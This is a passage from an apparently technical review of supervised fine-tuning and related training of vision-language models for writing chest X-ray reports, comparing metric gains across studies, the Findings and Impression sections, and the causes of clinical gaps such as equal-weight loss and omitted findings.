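Ordinary SFT on reports raised BLEU-2, the word-matching score, fivefold but RadGraph-F1 by only 56%. It accounted for 93% of the whole pipeline's gain in BLEU-2 but 36% of its gain in RadGraph-F1.

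In the next stage, training on the 13,000 region-by-region examples lowered BLEU-2 by a third but raised RadGraph-F1 by 0.035, more than half the gain from the 120,000 ordinary reports. Musinguzi and colleagues attribute the drop in BLEU-2 to shorter reports, which BLEU penalizes. Both stages used supervised fine-tuning, so what the model has to predict seems to matter as well as how much data it gets. The comparison isn't quite fair to the ordinary reports, though, because the region-by-region examples built on what the model had already learned from them.

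The two teams fine-tuned the same model on reports from the same hospital, but SFT raised RadGraph-F1 by 0.134 for Liu and colleagues and by 0.061 for Musinguzi and colleagues. Liu's team trained for three passes instead of two and gave the model the Indication and Comparison text along with the image. The teams may also have used different versions of RadGraph. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters, so no single figure describes the gain from SFT, even for this model and hospital.

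The absolute scores also need care. In the tests by Musinguzi and colleagues, the purpose-built model MAIRA-2 reached a RadGraph-F1 of 0.271 on the Indiana cases but only 0.129 on the Boston cases, barely above the untuned general model. A purpose-built model should clearly outperform an untuned one. The most likely explanation is that the test used only single frontal images, whereas MAIRA-2's developers designed it to use earlier images and context as well. Changes from one stage to the next, measured by one team in one set-up, are more reliable than comparisons with outside models.

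### How many reports it takes

In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, an earlier and smaller general model from Alibaba, and compared SFT on 25,000 and 100,000 texts. A language model produced each text by rewriting a Boston report as one or two pages of step-by-step reasoning, in the style of 100 cases that radiologists had narrated aloud.

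The test also differed from report writing, since the model had to list the abnormalities on 518 frontal X-rays from Stanford, which radiologists had labeled by hand. The table gives the F1 score for some of the 14 labels and the average over all 14, with every label counting equally.

| Label | Untuned | SFT, 25,000 texts | SFT, 100,000 texts | SFT, 100,000 texts, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
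| Pleural effusion | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Lung opacity | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Oedema | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Lung lesion | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Pneumonia | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Average of 14 labels | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

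The first 25,000 texts raised the average by 0.09, and the next 75,000 raised it by another 0.08. Each additional text helped less, but the improvement had not levelled off. The gains also varied widely between findings. SFT nearly tripled the score for pleural effusion but barely changed the scores for pneumothorax, lung lesions and pneumonia, which are among the findings a doctor would least want a report to miss. RL improved all three considerably.

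The amount of SFT data hardly mattered after RL. Models fine-tuned on 25,000 and 100,000 texts before RL both finished at about 0.60. But RL used labels from all 227,000 Boston studies, so even the model with less SFT data was trained on many X-rays.

This is better evidence of improved image reading than the Boston scores, because the X-rays came from another hospital and a list of abnormalities can't score higher by matching the style of Boston reports. The comparison with the untuned model is imperfect, because that model didn't follow the list format and had to answer a yes-or-no question for each label instead. Myronenko and colleagues report that in earlier work on Google's MedGemini, separate yes-or-no questions gave higher scores than asking for all labels at once, so the difference in format probably didn't exaggerate the gain.

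Another weakness of the F1 score is that it can rise when a model merely learns how common each abnormality is. If a label applies to a share p of the images, a model that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.67 for a label on half the images and 0.18 for a label on one in ten. A model fine-tuned on reports learns which findings are common, so some of its improvement on frequent labels could come from better guessing. Guessing is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, but the published scores aren't enough to estimate how much it contributes.

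A much larger experiment on ultrasound shows the same gap between wording and content. *Towards Real-World Ultrasound Understanding* (2026) compared training on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of about 1.5 million samples, more than twice the number of public chest X-ray studies in English. BERTScore was already competitive at 25%. The clinical F1 score was much lower and was still rising at 100%. Ultrasound exams differ from chest X-rays, so this only suggests that collecting more X-ray reports would still help.

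### A weaker starting model

A general model that starts with little ability can gain less from the same kind of training. In *MMRad-22K*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Anole-7B, a general model that can generate images as well as text. They trained it on data from about 22,000 Boston studies using LoRA with a rank of 16, which changed only a small part of the model.

The team compared several training targets. In the end-to-end version, the model wrote the report directly from the X-ray. In another, it first wrote observations for regions such as the lungs and the mediastinum (the space between the lungs that contains the heart). In the most elaborate version, it also generated a close-up picture of each region before writing. The last two rows are general models that the team tested without fine-tuning.

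| Version | BLEU-2 | RadGraph (entities and relations) | RaTEScore | RadCliQ (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anole, untuned | 0.034 | 0.070 | 0.464 | 2.10 |
| Anole, end-to-end | 0.040 | 0.099 | 0.462 | 1.82 |
| Anole, regional text first | 0.075 | 0.133 | 0.493 | 1.54 |
| Anole, regional text and pictures first | 0.090 | 0.173 | 0.529 | 1.39 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untuned | 0.054 | 0.144 | 0.530 | 1.36 |
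| InternVL3.5-8B, untuned | 0.059 | 0.145 | 0.532 | 1.32 |

End-to-end training, the method closest to ordinary SFT, helped only modestly. It raised 1/RadCliQ by 15%, compared with 54% for Liu and colleagues, and did not improve RaTEScore at all. The more detailed targets helped much more, but the best version of Anole only matched an untuned Qwen3-VL-8B overall. Anole was ahead on BLEU-2 and RadGraph, equal on RaTEScore and slightly behind on RadCliQ. Choosing a better general model therefore improved scores about as much as the entire adaptation did.

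The small dataset, the limited LoRA update and the weak starting model could each explain the modest end-to-end gain, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The test set was also small, with 237 patients.

Fine-tuning on report text can even make a model worse. In a spine MRI experiment in *Beyond Fluency* (2026), training MedGemma-4B, a medically adapted model, on findings for each disc between the vertebrae improved its scores, but training it directly on report text lowered them. The model trained on report text began mentioning a disc between "L6" and "L7", although the lower back normally has five vertebrae and those labels never appeared in the training data. In this experiment, as with Anole, a target broken down by body part led to better scores than plain report text.

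### General and medical models on identical data

The same fine-tuning may also work differently for a general model than for a medically adapted one. In *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B and MedGemma-4B on the same 2,000 Boston X-rays to predict the 14 labels, not to write reports. They froze both image encoders and adjusted only the language models, using LoRA.

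Each model learned from four kinds of target. One was the list of labels alone. The other three put an explanation before the list, either a short free-form analysis, a longer narrative or a 12-step checklist that radiologists had helped design. Gemini 2.5 wrote these explanations with access to the correct labels. The scores are average F1 over the labels on 500 other Boston X-rays.

| Training target | Qwen2.5-VL-3B (general) | MedGemma-4B (medical) |
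|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.080 | 0.241 |
| Short analysis, then labels | 0.131 | 0.253 |
| Narrative, then labels | 0.075 | 0.180 |
| 12-step checklist, then labels | 0.208 | 0.139 |

The checklist was the best training target for Qwen, the general model, and the worst for MedGemma, the medical one. Berger and colleagues suggest that MedGemma can already connect an image to a label, while Qwen needs the checklist to guide it through the image. They attribute MedGemma's score of 0.253 to the labels-only target in their conclusion but to the short analysis in their results. MedGemma still did better than Qwen when each was trained on its best target.

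The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Several of the 14 labels are uncommon, and the average weights all labels equally, so a few images can shift it. Formatting also accounts for part of the difference. After training on narratives, Qwen gave an unreadable answer for 17% of the images and MedGemma for 21%. The paper gives no score for untuned Qwen on the same 500 images, so the experiment doesn't show how much training improved the general model.

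Supervised fine-tuning lowered MedGemma's average F1 on one test set and raised it on another. On 518 Stanford X-rays, the score fell from 0.362 to 0.282. On 488 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, where the test covered nine labels, it rose from 0.243 to 0.299. Training on a small set of examples can evidently remove useful abilities as well as add them, and a single test set may show only one of these effects.

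With far more data, the advantage of earlier medical training may disappear. Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues (2026), in *RadImageNet-VQA*, fine-tuned models to answer questions about CT and MRI images, using a corpus built around 750,000 images. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 56.4% of the questions correctly, and Lingshu-7B, which has the same architecture but had earlier medical training, answered 60.4%. Afterwards their scores were nearly identical, and every model in the comparison had gained about 20 percentage points. A medically trained image encoder didn't help either, and a third model did better with the ordinary encoder.

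The two studies' results are consistent if earlier medical training matters most when there is little new data. This is only a guess, because the studies also differ in image type, task, model size, and whether the encoder was frozen. If it holds for chest X-rays, a hospital with a few thousand reports would do better to start from a medical model, while a team with all the public data could start from a general one.

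### Learned style or better reading

Training on reports can raise a general model's automatic scores in two ways. The model can learn the hospital's writing style, including the usual length, the order of topics and stock sentences such as "No pleural effusion or pneumothorax." It can also learn to recognise more on the image.

Learned style can introduce errors. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) found false comparisons with earlier exams even in reports on patients who had no earlier images. A phrase like "unchanged from prior" may still match the reference report and raise the score.

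In the experiments above, fine-tuning seems to have improved both report style and the reading of X-rays. Qwen3-VL's BLEU-2 rose fivefold while its RadGraph-F1 rose much less, which suggests that style accounts for a large share of the gain. The Stanford label scores suggest some real improvement in reading, mainly for effusions, opacities and other common findings. None of these experiments measures what percentage of the gain comes from each.

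Testing each model with and without the image would come closer. Let S be a model's score and I the part of it that depends on the image:

I = S(with image) − S(without image)

The gain from fine-tuning then splits into two parts:

total gain = [S(tuned, without image) − S(untuned, without image)] + [I(tuned) − I(untuned)]

The first bracket is the gain that doesn't depend on the image, from learning report style and which findings are common. The second is the gain from using the image better. For example, Liu and colleagues report scores of 0.625 before fine-tuning and 0.962 after. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the models had scored 0.60 and 0.85 without the image. Of the total gain of 0.337, 0.25 would then come from learned text and only 0.087 from the image. If the scores without the image were instead 0.60 and 0.65, most of the gain would come from the image. The published scores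 are compatible with either case, because the main results of these before-and-after experiments don't include a test without the image.

Similar tests on other models show that the control is worth running. *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (2026) gave several purpose-built models an entirely black image. One of them, RGRG, still wrote ten pieces of report, compared with an average of 12.8 for real X-rays. RadCarve, the model the paper introduces, wrote one, down from an average of 5.6. One image is too few to measure the effect, but the example shows that a trained model can produce most of a report from a blank image.

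A black image is also unlike anything in the training data, so a model may react to it strangely. Swapping in a different real X-ray avoids this. *ModaLens* (2026) did so with MedGemma-27B on 3,199 Boston cases, usually using another image from the same patient. The model answered questions about findings, with or without a written report in the prompt. Swapping the image changed its answers less often when it had the report, which suggests that it relied on the text instead of the image. The same could happen to a report-writing model that receives the patient's previous report.

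Text-only tests can also expose a weak benchmark. Butsanets and colleagues removed the images from two older sets of medical questions, and models still answered 11.5% to 33% of them correctly. On the team's own open-ended questions, accuracy without images fell to between 2% and 10%.

Another control would be to fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same reports after shuffling them, so that each X-ray comes with another patient's report. This copy would learn the hospital's style and how often each finding occurs, but not what findings look like. Subtracting its score from that of the properly trained model would give a fairly direct estimate of what the model learned about images. The control would also take little compute, since the SFT stage for Qwen3-VL took Musinguzi and colleagues three hours on eight GPUs. The estimate would still have the faults of the score it was based on,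 so it would work best with labels that radiologists had assigned from the images.

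## Findings and Impressions compared

Liu and colleagues scored Findings and Impression together, so their 54% gain for Qwen3-VL could combine a large gain on one section with a small gain on the other. The few studies that score the sections separately disagree about which is easier for a model and which gains more from training, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they score.

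### Two writing tasks

An Impression often needs more information than the image provides. Alzughaibi reprints this example from the Indiana collection: "Stable cardiomegaly without acute cardiopulmonary abnormality." The word "stable" depends on an earlier film, and whether an abnormality counts as acute can depend on the patient's symptoms. A model that receives only today's image has neither the earlier film nor the symptoms to go on. Impressions that recommend a CT scan or a repeat film need still more context, such as what the treating doctor already knows.

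The division between the sections isn't strict. The Findings section of a Boston report reprinted in *Toward Clinically Explainable AI for Medical Diagnosis* (Zhu, Pu and colleagues, 2025) describes an opacity as "worrisome for pneumonia". A model trained only on Findings therefore learns some interpretation too.

There are also several ways to produce an Impression. Call the image x, the Findings F and the Impression M. A model that writes a whole report in the usual order works through

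p(F, M | x) = p(F | x) × p(M | F, x)

so its Impression depends on the image and on the Findings it has just written, including any mistakes in them. Other models write M from the image alone, with no Findings in between. A third kind never receives the image. It gets Findings as text and summarizes them. If a radiologist wrote those Findings, the hard part of reading the X-ray is already done, and a good score is no evidence that the model could have done it. If a model wrote them, the summary can be no better informed than the Findings were.

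Supervised fine-tuning also gives the Findings more weight than the Impression because the Findings are longer. At the average section lengths in ReXGradient-160K, they supply about three-quarters of the loss terms.

### A general model scored by section

Zhu and colleagues give the clearest before-and-after figures. They built their model, DeepMedix, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B for two passes on about 351,000 examples. About 297,000 of these were report-writing examples from Boston and Indiana, and the rest were mostly questions and answers about X-rays. They used separate prompts for the Findings and the Impression, each to be written directly from the image, without the patient's history or earlier exams.

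The table shows scores for untuned Qwen, then for DeepMedix. The first row averages 11 automatic scores, six of which compare wording. The label rows use CheXbert's labels in three ways. "Pooled" combines every label decision into one F1 score, so common labels affect it most. "Equal weight" averages the F1 scores of the individual labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The last row covers only the five labels that some papers use.

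| Score | Boston Findings | Boston Impressions | Indiana Findings | Indiana Impressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 scores | 0.114 → 0.248 | 0.147 → 0.225 | 0.071 → 0.248 | 0.072 → 0.285 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.037 → 0.159 | 0.028 → 0.138 | 0.026 → 0.210 | 0.016 → 0.282 |
| 14 labels, pooled | 0.214 → 0.396 | 0.305 → 0.374 | 0.130 → 0.385 | 0.183 → 0.585 |
| 14 labels, equal weight | 0.133 → 0.227 | 0.207 → 0.210 | 0.058 → 0.163 | 0.101 → 0.116 |
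| 5 labels, pooled | 0.177 → 0.448 | 0.364 → 0.431 | 0.028 → 0.245 | 0.139 → 0.191 |

On the overall average, Findings gained more than Impressions on the Boston reports (0.133 against 0.077), but Impressions gained more on the Indiana reports (0.213 against 0.177). Results from only one hospital could therefore be misleading about which section gains more.

The label scores are more consistent. With all 14 labels weighted equally, SFT improved the Findings by about 0.1 at both hospitals and barely changed the Impressions. The five-label score rose by 0.27 and 0.22 for the Findings, but only by 0.07 and 0.05 for the Impressions. So as far as these labels can measure clinical content, fine-tuning helped the Findings much more than the Impressions.

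Part of the difference on the Boston reports comes from the untuned model's scores. Before training, Qwen did far better on the five labels in its Impressions than in its Findings, and after training the two sections were almost level. It isn't clear why the untuned model's Findings scored so low. It was prompted to describe every structure in the image, and the labeling software may make more errors on a long description in an unfamiliar style.

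DeepMedix then went through two more training stages, a short one on 3,941 examples with written-out reasoning and then reinforcement learning. Unlike SFT, these stages raised the equal-weight score on the Impressions, from 0.210 to 0.270 for Boston and from 0.116 to 0.206 for Indiana. The RL reward for free-text answers used only wording scores, so the team had not trained the model directly on these labels.

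The Indiana figures don't measure performance at an unfamiliar hospital, because the training data included 5,702 Indiana examples and the prompt identified each X-ray as coming from Indiana University. The Indiana test set had only 714 examples across both sections, so the scores for rare labels depend on a few patients. The experiment also covers only one model, and nobody has repeated it with the patient history and earlier images that an Impression often needs.

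### When "no acute process" is enough

On the Indiana Impressions, the pooled 14-label score more than tripled, from 0.183 to 0.585, while the equal-weight score and the five-label score hardly moved. This is probably because the model learned to write that the X-ray was normal.

Many Impressions are a single stock phrase, such as "No acute cardiopulmonary process." Suppose that, out of 100 patients, 60 have a normal X-ray and the other 40 have 60 abnormal labels between them. A program that ignores the image and writes the stock phrase every time gets 60 "no finding" labels right and 40 wrong, and misses all 60 abnormal labels. Its pooled F1 is

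2 × 60 / (2 × 60 + 40 + 60) = 0.55

An imaginary program that writes the same normal sentence for every patient could have an F1 of 0.75 for "no finding" and zero for the other 13 labels. Its equal-weight score would be 0.75 / 14 = 0.05, and its score on the five abnormality labels would be zero. These numbers are invented, but DeepMedix's Indiana Impressions have a similar profile, with a high pooled score and low scores elsewhere. DeepMedix scored above zero on the five labels, so it wasn't writing the same sentence for everyone.

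DeepSeek-VL-7B, a general model with no radiology training, shows the same pattern. It scored 0.47 on the pooled 14 labels for Indiana Impressions, ahead of the medically adapted MedGemma at 0.41, but on the five abnormality labels it scored 0.06 and MedGemma scored 0.29.

Scores that compare wording are even easier to raise this way. If the reference is four words long and the model writes the same four, the BLEU score is perfect. A Findings section for the same normal patient has several sentences about the heart, lungs and pleura, which a radiologist can order and phrase in many ways, so an exact match is much less likely. This may be why fine-tuning raised BLEU-2 on the Indiana Impressions from 0.016 to 0.282, the largest gain in the table for a score that compares wording.

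The stock phrase is the right Impression when the X-ray is normal, and a general model that writes a long paragraph instead is less useful. But the model's average score comes mostly from patients who needed the least help.

### Structured reports

The largest comparison of the two sections is a benchmark called Structured Radiology Report Generation (SRRG), introduced in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation* (2025). Delbrouck, Xu and colleagues built it by having GPT-4 rewrite the Boston and Stanford reports to a fixed template. Findings go under headings such as "Pleura" and "Cardiovascular", and the Impression becomes a numbered list with the most important item first. The rewriting also removed references to earlier exams, which are one of the things that make real Impressions difficult.

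The team fine-tuned four purpose-built radiology models and no general-purpose ones. Their main results give scores only after training, so they show how well the trained models write each section but not how much training helped. Besides the familiar scores, the team used a disease score that compares 55 finer labels in the generated and reference reports.

On the benchmark's own test set, Impressions usually scored higher than Findings. Their lead on the disease score ranged from 4% for RaDialog to 23% for CheXagent. BERTScore was 0.57 to 0.62 for Impressions and 0.29 to 0.35 for Findings. RadGraph-F1 was also higher for Impressions in three of the models, but RaDialog scored slightly higher on Findings (0.138 against 0.123).

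Delbrouck and colleagues conclude that Findings are harder to write. That may be true, but there are other explanations for the gap:

- The scoring is stricter for Findings. A heading that the model leaves out, or adds when the reference doesn't have it, scores zero.
- The models had more Impressions to learn from, about 406,000 compared with 182,000 Findings.
- The main scores ignore the order of the list. When the team compared the first generated item with the first reference item, the second with the second, and so on, RadGraph-F1 for the small CheXpert Plus baseline fell from 0.221 to 0.102 on Impressions but only from 0.150 to 0.123 on Findings. Findings were then ahead.

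A related experiment suggests that the template and the scoring matter a good deal. In *Structuring Radiology Reports*, Moll, Fay and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to convert existing free-text reports into nearly the same template. The models received only the radiologist's text, without the X-ray. Their Impressions still scored about 20% higher than their Findings on average, close to the lead Impressions had for CheXagent, the CheXpert Plus baseline and MAIRA-2 on the SRRG disease score. Much of the SRRG gap may therefore have nothing to do with images.

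The gap reversed on outside data. Delbrouck and colleagues tested three of the models on 1,300 exams, each with at least one confirmed abnormality, from providers in eight US states. The table gives the score on the original test set, then the score on the outside exams.

| Model | RadGraph-F1, Findings | RadGraph-F1, Impressions | Disease score, Findings | Disease score, Impressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
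| CheXagent | 0.154 → 0.137 | 0.197 → 0.045 | 0.411 → 0.434 | 0.506 → 0.330 |
| CheXpert Plus baseline | 0.150 → 0.133 | 0.221 → 0.053 | 0.399 → 0.423 | 0.465 → 0.332 |
| MAIRA-2 | 0.190 → 0.173 | 0.204 → 0.048 | 0.437 → 0.445 | 0.504 → 0.325 |

The disease score for Findings rose slightly, while the scores for Impressions dropped sharply. RadGraph-F1 for Impressions fell by about three-quarters in all three models.

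Two differences between the outside exams and the original ones could each explain this. The outside exams include no normal X-rays, so a model can't score easily by writing "no acute process". They also come from other hospitals, where radiologists may choose and phrase their conclusions differently. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but a set of normal exams from the same eight states would have helped considerably.

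Difficulty also varies within the Findings section. On the 233 test reports that radiologists had reviewed, the CheXpert Plus baseline's disease score was 0.60 under the cardiovascular heading, 0.51 for devices such as tubes and catheters, 0.38 for the lungs and airways, and 0.11 for the abdomen. Most chest X-rays are taken mainly to examine the lungs, so the average for the whole section doesn't show the baseline's weakness in the part that matters most.

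### Impressions written from text

Alzughaibi's assessment of RadVLM separates the two steps of writing a report. The model first wrote Findings from a single frontal image, then wrote an Impression from its own Findings without using a radiologist's text.

Alongside the RadGraph-F1 of 0.25 for the Findings, Alzughaibi reports a mean BERTScore of 0.50 and a mean CheXbert label similarity of 0.39 for the Impressions. The two sections are scored with different metrics, and BERTScore is usually higher than RadGraph-F1 on the same text, so the 0.50 doesn't mean that RadVLM wrote better Impressions than Findings. There is also no score for the model before its radiology training.

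The printed examples show how the second step can introduce errors. For one patient, RadVLM's Findings described a "moderate enlargement" of the heart, but its Impression described the same heart as markedly enlarged. For another, the Findings mentioned a large effusion on the right, and the Impression reported "an increase" in it, although the model had no earlier image to compare. The Impressions were also easier to read than the radiologists' (a US school grade of 11.7 against 15.3 on a standard readability formula), which may make such errors harder to spot.

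One radiologist reviewed 100 of the cases and found that the reports used stock phrasing in about 41, missed subtle abnormalities in about 23, prioritized the Impression poorly in about 9 and put a finding on the wrong side in about 6. The counts are rough because they come from a single reviewer who wasn't blinded, but stock phrasing is to be expected from a model trained on thousands of near-identical normal reports.

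Summarizing a radiologist's own Findings is a separate line of research, mostly on scans other than chest X-rays. *An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation* describes a language model for CT, ultrasound and MRI reports. Its developers collected 372,716 reports from the University of California San Francisco's main medical center and tested the model there and at a second hospital, Zuckerberg San Francisco General. They evaluated it with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps.

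| Scan | Main center | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 0.465 | 0.407 |
| Ultrasound | 0.442 | 0.379 |
| MRI | 0.510 | 0.246 |

For comparison, DeepMedix's Impressions, written directly from the X-ray, had a ROUGE-L of 0.209 on the Boston reports and 0.322 on the Indiana reports. The comparison is loose because the scans and hospitals differ, but a model would very likely do better when given a radiologist's Findings.

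The MRI score halved at the second hospital, even though both hospitals belong to one institution and the model didn't have to read any images. Either the second hospital's radiologists word or select their conclusions differently, or its mix of MRI exams is different. If the first is true, an Impression depends heavily on local habit, which would also help to explain why the SRRG Impressions did so much worse on outside exams. But a word-overlap score can't distinguish a different habit from a worse conclusion.

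### Training on both sections

Srivastav, Ranjit and colleagues (2024), of Microsoft's MAIRA team, studied whether training a model on one section helps it write the other. Their paper, *MAIRA at RRG24*, describes their work for a 2024 competition in which every team trained on the same collection of reports. They trained one version of their purpose-built model to write only Findings and another to write either section on request, then compared the two versions' Findings.

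| Images used | Training | CheXbert-F1 | RadGraph-F1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | Findings only | 0.526 | 0.246 | 0.545 |
| Frontal | Both sections | 0.556 | 0.247 | 0.545 |
| Frontal and lateral | Findings only | 0.570 | 0.248 | 0.545 |
| Frontal and lateral | Both sections | 0.597 | 0.263 | 0.558 |

Adding Impressions raised CheXbert-F1 by about 0.03 in both cases. The other two scores improved only when the model also had lateral images. The gains are small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

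More training data is a simpler explanation for the better Findings than the idea that learning to summarize makes a model better at describing. In the frontal-only runs, adding Impressions raised the number of training records from about 359,000 to 740,000, with three passes through the data each time. Many of the new records also came with new X-rays, since the collection had Impressions for about 182,000 Stanford exams but Findings for only 45,000. A fairer test would have used the same exams in both runs. The team didn't report the reverse comparison, so it is unknown whether training on Findings improves Impressions, though that seems at least as plausible.

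On the competition's hidden test set, the model trained on both sections did about equally well on each. RadGraph-F1 was 0.255 for Findings and 0.253 for Impressions. CheXbert-F1 was higher for Findings (0.579 against 0.533), and ROUGE-L was higher for Impressions (0.285 against 0.266).

The ReXrank leaderboard scores the Findings alone and the Findings and Impression as one text, but not the Impression alone. On its private test set of 10,000 exams, Zhang and colleagues found that adding the Impression lowered MedVersa's 1/RadCliQ from 1.01 to 0.98 and raised that of a CheXpert Plus baseline from 0.83 to 0.85. They suggest that the baseline benefits from having a separate model for each section, but this is a guess from two models, and the differences are small. The score of the general-purpose GPT-4V rose from 0.63 to 0.66.

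On the Stanford exams, by contrast, all six models that wrote both sections scored much lower on the combined text than on Findings alone. MedVersa dropped from 0.72 to 0.49 and GPT-4V from 0.57 to 0.43. Most Stanford reports have no separate Findings section, so a model that writes one probably loses points for text that the reference doesn't contain. A combined score can therefore depend as much on how a hospital lays out its reports as on how well the model writes them.

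### The missing experiment

Of these studies, only Zhu and colleagues' scored a general model on each section before and after SFT. In that study, SFT improved the wording of both sections, and it improved the labeled clinical content of Findings much more than that of Impressions. None of the studies had radiologists judge the two sections separately before and after training a general model on X-ray reports.

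A better experiment would start with exams that have both sections, and train and test the same model on all of them. It would then produce each test Impression in three ways: from the image alone, from the model's own Findings, and from the radiologist's Findings. Let S be the quality of the resulting Impressions. Then

S(radiologist's Findings) − S(model's Findings)

estimates how much the model loses by misreading the X-ray, and whatever still separates S(radiologist's Findings) from a radiologist's own Impression is the cost of poor selection and judgement. Running this before and after fine-tuning would show which of the two costs the training reduces. The scores would have to come from readers who have the patient's history and earlier films, because an Impression can be a faithful summary of the Findings and still be the wrong advice.

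## Why training on reports leaves clinical gaps

In most of the experiments above, supervised fine-tuning improved a model's wording more than its clinical content and barely changed the scores for pneumothorax and lung lesions. Researchers have proposed four causes, with better evidence for some than for others: a loss that treats all words alike, incomplete reports, too few examples of rare findings, and training that improves writing but not image reading.

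### A loss that weights every word equally

Suppose a 60-word report describes a normal chest apart from four words, "small left apical pneumothorax". To keep the arithmetic simple, let each word be one token, and let a partly trained model give each of the 56 routine words a probability of 0.80 and each of the other four a probability of 0.10. The loss is

56 × 0.223 + 4 × 2.303 = 12.5 + 9.2 = 21.7

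Doubling the probability of each of the four important words to 0.20 would lower the loss by 2.8, and raising the probability of the routine words from 0.80 to 0.84 would lower it by 2.7. Training therefore rewards a small improvement in predicting the hospital's phrasing about as much as a large improvement in predicting the only abnormality. The model also gets far more practice on the routine words, which recur in nearly every report.

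The way programs choose words adds to the problem. Suppose that, based on the image, the model gives "Small" a probability of 0.3 and "No" a probability of 0.7 at the start of the pneumothorax sentence. A program that always picks the most probable word will write "No pneumothorax". Most doctors would look again if they knew there was a 30% chance of a pneumothorax, but the report omits that uncertainty.

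An experiment in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) supports the premise that much of the diagnosis depends on a few words. Hiding the 10% of tokens that a gradient-based method rated most important changed the diagnosis labels in 32.7% of 10,000 model-written samples, compared with 16.4% for hiding random tokens.

That experiment doesn't test whether equal weighting harms training. *Visual Alignment of Medical Vision-Language Models for Grounded Radiology Report Generation* (Bose, Rajendran and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, because one of its baselines is ordinary SFT of LLaVA-Med v1.5, a medically adapted model. On the Indiana reports, SFT raised BLEU from 8.6 to 14.6 (out of 100), but the F1 score on 14 labels fell from 40.6 to 38.8 and GREEN from 0.14 to 0.11. On the Boston reports, BLEU nearly tripled, the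 label score stayed flat and GREEN rose slightly, from 0.08 to 0.10. All these scores are very low, and SFT did improve clinical content for Qwen models in the experiments described earlier, so equal weighting seems to slow clinical learning without preventing it.

Changing the training objective helps too. *CARE-X* (Ranjit, Porya and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a chest X-ray model, then trained it further with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Accuracy on 41,007 questions about X-rays rose from 90.8% to 94.0%, or about a third fewer errors. The second stage also gave the model more training, so the reward may not account for all of the gain.

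The most direct fix is to weight the loss. For eye reports, *Weighting What Matters* (2026) describes a loss that multiplies the contribution of 56 clinical keywords by a factor above 1, then rescales the total. With a factor of 5, the four words in the example above would go from 7% of the total weight to 26%. *HERO* (2026) applies a similar idea during reinforcement learning, giving rare diagnostic terms more weight than stock phrases. Keyword weights are crude, though, because "pneumothorax" gets the same boost in "no pneumothorax", which is usually a routine phrase, as it does when the report finds one.

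### Findings that reports leave out

When a report doesn't give the size of the heart, the heart may be normal, or the radiologist may not have thought its size worth mentioning. SFT trains the model to leave it out in both cases.

*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* measured how often reports omit something visible by having two radiologists re-read Stanford X-rays for three findings. A finding counted as present if either radiologist thought it at least probable.

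| Finding | Present, but not in the report | Report silent, but finding present |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 16 of 142 (11%) | 16 of 81 (20%) |
| Atelectasis | 21 of 55 (38%) | 21 of 213 (10%) |
| Cardiomegaly | 14 of 32 (44%) | 14 of 195 (7%) |

The last column shows the error rate of a training set that treats unmentioned findings as absent. Both columns are probably inflated because only one of the two radiologists had to identify a finding for it to count, and the counts are small.

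The team then tested whether such omissions make a model under-report. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of reports by raising the probability of the better one relative to the other. A language model edited each draft into two versions, one that mentioned a finding and one that left it out. If the original report mentioned the finding, the version that included it counted as better. If the report was silent, plain DPO counted the version without it as better, which is wrong whenever the radiologist had simply skipped the finding.

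The correction uses a little algebra. Let α be the share of all X-rays that truly show the finding. The loss one would like to minimize is

R = α P⁺ + (1 − α) N⁻

P⁺ is the average penalty, on X-rays with the finding, for failing to prefer the version that mentions it. N⁻ is the average penalty, on X-rays without the finding, for failing to prefer the version that omits it. Nobody can compute N⁻, because the silent reports include hidden cases. But the same omission penalty averaged over all X-rays, A⁻, is a mixture of the two groups:

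A⁻ = α P⁻ + (1 − α) N⁻

where P⁻ is the omission penalty on X-rays with the finding. Substituting gives

R = α P⁺ + A⁻ − α P⁻

Every term can now be estimated from the reports that mention the finding and the full set of X-rays, if α is known and radiologists omit the finding at random.

In a controlled test with MedGemma, the team deleted the finding from 10%, 20% and 30% of the reports on patients known to have it. With plain DPO, the model detected fewer true cases as more reports omitted the finding. The corrected version still detected 76% to 77% of them at 30%. This is good evidence that omissions cause under-reporting, although the test was designed to meet both conditions.

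Real omissions are harder to correct. On 500 Stanford X-rays with labels from five radiologists, the corrected training recovered more of the findings missing from the original reports than plain DPO did, but the team considers the sample too small to be sure of a consistent gain. The corrected training didn't help with cardiomegaly, the finding with the highest omission rate. A statistical test showed that radiologists don't omit cardiomegaly at random, and one likely reason is that they leave it out of intensive care reports when the doctor only wants to know where a tube is. Some models also raised more false alarms after the training.

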